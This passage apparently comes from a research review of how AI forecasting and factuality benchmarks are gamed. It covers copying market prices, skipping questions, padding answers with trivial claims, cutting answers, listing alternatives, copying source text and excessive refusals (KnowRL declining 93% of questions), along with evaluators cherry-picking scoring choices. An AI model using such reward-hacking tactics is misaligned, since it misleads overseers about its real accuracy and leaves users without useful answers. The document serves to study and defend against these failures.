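Repeating the market price is a sensible forecast if the price is likely to be more accurate than the model's own estimate. But it reveals little about the model's judgement, so readers need to know what score a model would get by only copying prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that score from the benchmark's published rules.

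For each market question, the benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the deadline from the forecaster's Brier score. On resolved questions, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market averaged 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. For the leaderboard, the benchmark adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions (0.0769 in August 2026) to this difference and converts the total to a Brier Index. Someone who copies the deadline price has a difference of zero and an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or 72.3. Copying the supplied price, which is ten days older and slightly less accurate, scores 70.9.

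| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the deadline | 72.3 |
| Copying the supplied price | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the supplied price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without a price | 51.5 |

When they were not given a price, the test models scored barely higher than a constant forecast of 50%. Supplying the price raised their score by over 16 points, but they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than a forecast that copied the supplied price.

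Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is a little harsh because it uses the deadline price, which was not in the prompt. Cassi AI and the superforecasters beat the market in tests without the correction. Dominus argues that such tests are fair for these two because others had singled them out in advance.

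Both the line and the published scores move as questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their difference from the market was still −0.0173. The questions that had resolved since April were harder for the market, which raised the amount the benchmark adds to everyone's score. Dominus therefore recommends quoting the difference from the market and drawing the copier's score on the leaderboard.

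The organisers mainly address copying through a separate Baseline ranking in which models see no prices and have no search tools, though Dominus reports that they plan to retire it. Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots for the same reason. Hiding information works less well for systems that can search the web, since they can find market prices themselves. A close match alone doesn't show whether a system copied the price or reached a similar forecast independently.

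Compound questions could test whether an AI system can judge how events are related. Markets rarely offer a price for two arbitrary events happening together, and multiplying the separate prices assumes the events are independent. To forecast more accurately than that product, a system would have to estimate the relationship itself.

### Leaving questions blank

ForecastBench's original rule for missing answers let models gain even more easily, by skipping market questions. For each skipped question, the benchmark filled in the market price on the deadline, which was more recent than the price in the prompt. Karger and colleagues chose this rule so that people who copied prices from the market websites would have no advantage over those who didn't.

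On the full set of 1,000 questions, these automatic answers had a Brier score of 0.048 on the market half, while GPT-4o, the best single model on that half, scored 0.069. The automatic answers did well partly because the benchmark scored forecasts on unresolved questions against the latest market price, which had often hardly changed. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.162 on the dataset half. If its developers had submitted only those forecasts and left every market question blank, its overall score would have been (0.162 + 0.048)/2 = 0.105, better than the leading model's 0.123.

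There is no sign that anyone did this, and Karger and colleagues report that the top models answered every question. The rules have since become stricter. According to Dominus, a system must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark assigns a forecast of 0.5 to any question left unanswered. Leaving a question blank therefore usually worsens a system's score. If the market price is 0.95 and the event happens, copying the price gives a Brier score of 0.0025 and a blank gives 0.25.

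## How claim-based factuality scores are gamed

A model that writes long answers can game its factuality score, meaning it can raise the score without making the answers more accurate or more useful. ForecastBench's early rules had a similar flaw, because they would have let a model gain by leaving questions blank. Gaming needn't be deliberate, since training a model to get a high score reinforces whatever raises the score, and padding an answer or cutting it short is often easier than getting more facts right.

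### Padding, cutting and listing alternatives

Suppose a biography makes ten claims and six are true, so its factual precision is 60%. Adding ten true claims on any subject would raise that to 16 of 20, or 80%. The added claims could restate one safe fact in ten ways, state the obvious, such as that the person has a name, or describe the town where the person was born. True claims that don't help answer the question are called filler claims.

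Cutting claims can raise precision even more than padding does. If the model keeps only the two claims it is surest of and both are true, precision is 100%. Cutting also works under the all-or-nothing rule, whereas padding fails because the four false claims are still in the answer.

A model that doesn't know whether someone studied at Oxford or Cambridge can state that she studied at both. If exactly one is right, listing both always gets 1 of 2 claims right, while guessing gets 1 of 1 half the time and 0 of 1 otherwise. Both average 50%, so precision alone gives no reason to list both. But listing both always produces one true claim, while guessing produces half a true claim on average, so listing scores higher under metrics that also reward the number of true claims, such as F1@K. The advantage is largest under a checklist whose only criterion is whether the answer mentions the right university.

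### Biographies with almost no content

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Core*, tested how far padding can raise a score. They wrote trivial and repetitive biographies of five people, used Mistral 7B to generate many more in the same style, and trained Mistral and the much older GPT-2 on the results. One trivial example includes the claims that Song Kang "has a name" and "won't live forever". A repetitive one states in about twenty different ways that Kalki Koechlin is Indian.

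| Biographies | FACTSCORE | FACTSCORE with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did by writing normal biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about the person to repeat safely.

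Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in normal biographies, then added sentences from the specially trained models. The falsified biographies outscored the originals on FACTSCORE after fewer than ten sentences were added, but never outscored them when Core was used.

Trivial answers raised scores less where normal answers already scored high. On questions about culture and geography, Mistral's normal answers scored about 80%, and trivial ones scored only 7 points higher.

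### How Core selects claims

Core works between the decomposer and the verifier. It gives each claim a weight *wᵢ* and keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight,

maximise Σ *wᵢxᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is 1 if claim *i* stays and 0 if not. No claim in the set may imply another, which removes repetition. A chosen share of the claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, which limits invented claims. The verifier then checks the claims that remain, and the score is their factual precision. The weights affect only which claims stay.

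To remove obvious claims, Jiang and colleagues wrote a short list of statements that are true of nearly everyone with a biography, such as "X is a person" and "X is famous". A claim's weight is

*w* = −log *P*(claim, given a statement on the list),

using whichever statement makes the claim most probable. A small deduction then makes the weight of an obvious claim negative, so Core drops it.

For example, suppose a decomposer extracts four claims about the footballer Adil Rami: he exists, he is a footballer, he plays football and he played football for AC Milan. "He exists" has a weight of about zero, so it is removed. If one in a hundred people on the list of subjects is a footballer, "he is a footballer" has a weight of −log 0.01, or 4.6. If one in ten thousand played for AC Milan, that claim has a weight of 9.2. It also implies the other two claims about football, so only the AC Milan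 claim is kept. If that claim were false, removing the other three would lower the score from 3 of 4 to 0 of 1.

The weights can also catch listed alternatives. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an answer claiming that a coin landed both heads and tails. The decomposer lists the combined claim and its two halves. Core must choose between them, because the combined claim implies each half, and it keeps the combined claim if

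*P*(both) < *P*(heads) × *P*(tails).

A coin can't land both ways, so the left side is close to zero. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the answer scores 0 instead of 50%. This works only if the decomposer lists the combined claim. A decomposer that splits everything as finely as possible would give Core only the two halves.

Core is weaker against other kinds of gaming, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guard against every form. A specific fact about an unrelated subject is neither repetitive nor obvious, so Core gives it a high weight unless the evaluator turns on an optional relevance check. An answer that states only one specific fact can still score 100%. Core also depends on models that judge whether one claim implies another. It can considerably change the scores of answers that aren't gamed, and on medical questions it lowered the score of normal answers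 from 83.4% to 71.3%.

### Answers that leave things out

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) used Formula 1 races to measure omissions. Models explained decisions such as when a driver changed tyres, and the timing data supplied every fact that a full explanation should cover. The table shows three of the six models tested in Portuguese.

| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Facts covered | F1 |
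|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 4.3 | 88.7% | 46.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.4 | 88.6% | 51.1% | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.7 | 81.5% | 84.4% | 0.83 |

Grok had the highest precision of the six but the lowest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. In English, however, it had the highest F1, with 88% precision and 84% coverage of the facts, so precise answers don't have to be short. When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact that the data supported, their average coverage in English fell from 60% to 47%.

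Training on precision can make the omissions worse. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with several rewards. Precision and recall in the table come from questions based on Wikipedia, and recall reaches its maximum at 32 supported claims. The last column shows how often a judge model chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on a separate set of questions.

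| Reward | Precision | Recall | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.2% | 50.3% | |
| FACTSCORE | 64.7% | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| FACTSCORE plus number of claims | 56.8% | 61.6% | 70.3% |
| Checklist plus truthfulness | 59.7% | 66.3% | 79.3% |

With FACTSCORE as the reward, precision rose by more than 11 points, but the judge preferred the original answers about 70% of the time. Li and colleagues call this a "less-is-better" strategy. Their remedy, in the last row, adds a checklist for each question. To build it, they have the original model answer the question eight times, check its claims against Wikipedia, and keep the important ones that Wikipedia supports. The trained model is rewarded for covering that list. This encourages it to include facts the original model could already produce, but gives it no credit for facts missing from those eight answers.

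*Beyond Precision* (2026) avoids that limit by taking its reference facts from documents retrieved for the question. But a checklist can encourage padding if extra claims aren't penalized. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) therefore combines coverage of the checklist with a stricter kind of precision, the share of an answer's units that are both correct and necessary.

### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues ran into several of these problems when they used VeriScore for reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and answers like those with the highest rewards become more likely. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one of their early models replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

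Their full reward adds relevance to the precision and detail terms described earlier. For an answer with *S* supported claims out of *T*, it is

*S*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ × relevance.

The first term discourages false claims, and the second discourages saying too little. Relevance, meant to discourage filler, is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above the original model's and 0 if not. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

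The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights on the terms to test them. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o, a separate and stronger judge, provided the scores in the last column.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
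| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision gave the answers that the judge liked least. Chen and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant. It made many more supported claims than the original model, so reporting precision and detail together would not have exposed the problem.

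Their main model uses precision and relevance and sets λ to zero. Its precision is 23.1 points higher than the original's, and it makes 23% more supported claims. It could gain detail without the second term because dividing by *T* + 1 already slightly favours longer answers.

The relevance term is too small to rule out filler. Suppose one answer about Wildes makes five relevant claims, three of them true, and the judge prefers it. It earns 3/6 + 0.1 = 0.6. Another answer makes one true claim about him and 19 true ones about immigration law, and the judge rejects it. It still earns 20/21, or 0.95. The relevance term can change the ranking only when the answers' precision is already similar. Since the training compares answers to the same question, their precision may be similar often enough to explain the good results. Chen and colleagues did not have people check those results, and they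 used VeriScore both as the basis of the reward and as the main measure of success.

### Five methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues tested this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four other proposed methods for making models more factual. They first tried to reproduce the published results in each method's original setting, but did not fully succeed for any method. They then applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and scored the results with VeriScore. The table shows the results for biographies.

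| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision with relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method gave a substantial improvement. FAITH has the highest precision only because its training reduced the average biography from 274 words to 3. FactGRPO's only statistically significant gain was 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, after the relevance filter.

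About two fifths of the biographies from each method that produced long answers contained filler claims. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims, as expected from the Wildes calculation. One of its answers scored 0.93 for precision with a statement that it had no information about a garden designer called Diego Suarez and a description of what garden designers do.

But there is little sign that the training increased the filler. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, which was at the bottom of the range for the methods that wrote long answers. The relevance filter also lowered FactGRPO's precision by 4 points, compared with 7 for the original model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the reward can be gamed than that this model learned to game it.

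The experiment is also a weak test of whether FactGRPO works, because Amatya and colleagues trained it for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They acknowledge that the result applies to this reduced version. On biographies, precision rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original study. Slow progress early in training could explain the smaller gain, although the number of supported claims fell in the shortened training and rose in the full training. *Only Say What You Know* provides some independent evidence for a VeriScore reward, reporting that the same Llama model improved when trained with one.

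Refusals can also produce a misleading gain on short questions, as they did with KnowRL. In the original study, its accuracy on a set of factual questions more than doubled. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of these questions and found a similar increase, from 2.0% to 5.7%. But this accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. The model declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

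### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind the three-term reward, scores each answer as a whole during training instead of splitting it into claims. In its method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, a verifier model compares the answer with a set of retrieved documents. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between them and 0 if it finds any.

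This removes the incentive to pad, because an extra true claim can't raise the reward above 1 or make up for an error. The table compares the method with a VeriScore reward on the model Qwen3 8B. The last column is a general helpfulness score based on a judge model's preferences.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
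| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had removed mostly errors. The VeriScore-trained model gave vaguer answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't mention a relevance term in that model's reward, so the comparison doesn't show that their method beats the full three-term version.

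The all-or-nothing reward strongly favours short answers, because any added claim could be wrong and lose the reward, while "I don't know" always earns it. To keep the model from exploiting this, training penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

The reward also depends on finding contradictions, but Song and colleagues found that search results often don't settle whether a claim is true. A model could therefore earn the reward by inventing details too obscure for any retrieved document to mention. The final test counted unsupported claims as false, so the fall in false claims suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale.

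A second team had less success with the method. *Only Say What You Know* reports average F1@K for its own versions of both rewards.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards did about equally well, and neither helped Qwen3 8B. Removing as many false claims as the original study did should have raised F1@K considerably, so the second team's model must have changed much less. The teams used different training questions, which may partly explain the difference.

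### Copying from the source

Models that answer from supplied documents can raise their scores by copying. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5 9B for the share of its sentences that the documents supported. Sentences the model wrote itself lacked support 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was an easy way to raise the reward. The team trained the model with this reward alone and with two common defences, penalties for departing from the original model and for copying.

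| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.1 | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% |
| With penalty for departing from the original | 92.3 | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0 | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% |

Each penalty stopped the extra copying but led to other problems, especially refusals and "empty" sentences. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All three versions received a higher reward than the original model, but their answers contained fewer of the expected facts.

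Pham and colleagues propose crediting a sentence only if the documents support it, the model didn't copy it, and it adds something to the question. They also compare individual sentences rather than whole answers, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in an otherwise good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, this method typically cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Two judge models rated the resulting answers about as good as the original models' answers. None of the other training methods did that well.

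### Choices that favour one model

Evaluators can also game a score after the model has answered, by choosing how to calculate it. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same answers in several ways.

| What changed | Score one way | Score another way |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of answers with no claims (FAITH, general questions) | 10.1% if they score zero | 78.1% if left out |
| Relevance filter (original model, general questions) | 61.8% without | 49.1% with |
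| Evidence source (original model, biographies) | 35.1% with web search | 14.0% with Wikipedia |
| *K* (original model, biographies) | F1@K of 0.44 if *K* is 5 | F1@K of 0.33 if *K* is 29 |

These choices can also affect conclusions about which model is better. FactGRPO's precision was slightly below the original model's with web search as evidence, but significantly above it with Wikipedia. FactGRPO's small gain on F1@K was significant when *K* was 20 but not when *K* was 23, and adding one model to the comparison was enough to cause that change. In the comparison where *K* was 5, it was that low only because five versions of FAITH were included, and their one-word answers lowered the median number of claims.

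A developer who tried both options for each of the first three choices, along with five values of *K*, would have 40 sets of results from the same answers. Reporting only the most favourable set could make an ineffective method look successful, even if every figure was correct.

People can also game these scores by repeating the scoring until a small difference becomes statistically significant, because the extracted claims vary randomly between runs. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

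Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 weren't claims. Where they agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for all claims, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). This estimate is rough because the sample was not representative and the two researchers agreed on just 78% of claims.

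The relevance filter made a similar mistake. Where the researchers agreed, they confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The filter therefore overestimates the amount of filler, so the "two fifths" figure is probably too high. Evaluators should publish scores with and without the filter, because leaving it out gives credit for filler and using it penalises some relevant detail.

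### What to settle before comparing models

Evaluators can remove most of this freedom by publishing their scoring rules before they see any answers. The rules should specify the questions, the exact versions of the decomposer and verifier, their prompts, and the evidence source. A saved copy of the evidence is better than live web search, which may return different results for the next model. The rules should also cover how to handle opinions, repeated claims, irrelevant claims, inconclusive verdicts and answers with no claims. If the evaluators use F1@K, they should choose *K* to suit the task and keep it when new models arrive. They should also choose the main comparison and a test for whether a difference is due to chance.

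Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts and refusal rates with every score, and releasing code that matches the published method. Matching code matters because even one setting can change the result. KnowRL's released code used a learning rate ten times the one in its paper, and the models that Amatya and colleagues trained at that rate ended up refusing nearly every question. Publishing the answers, claim lists and verdicts as well would let others recalculate the scores under different rules.

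The final test should also use a different method from the one that supplied the training reward. Pham and colleagues measured errors with a model from a different family than the one used in training, and had people check some of the results. Both methods may still give credit for filler, so the test also needs to measure whether the answers are useful.

Evaluators can test the scoring method on answers designed to game it. They might take an ordinary answer and make four more versions: one cut to its safest fact, one padded with obvious claims, one padded with true facts about another subject, and one that lists every plausible alternative. If any of these scores higher than the original, the scoring rules need changing before evaluators use them to compare systems.
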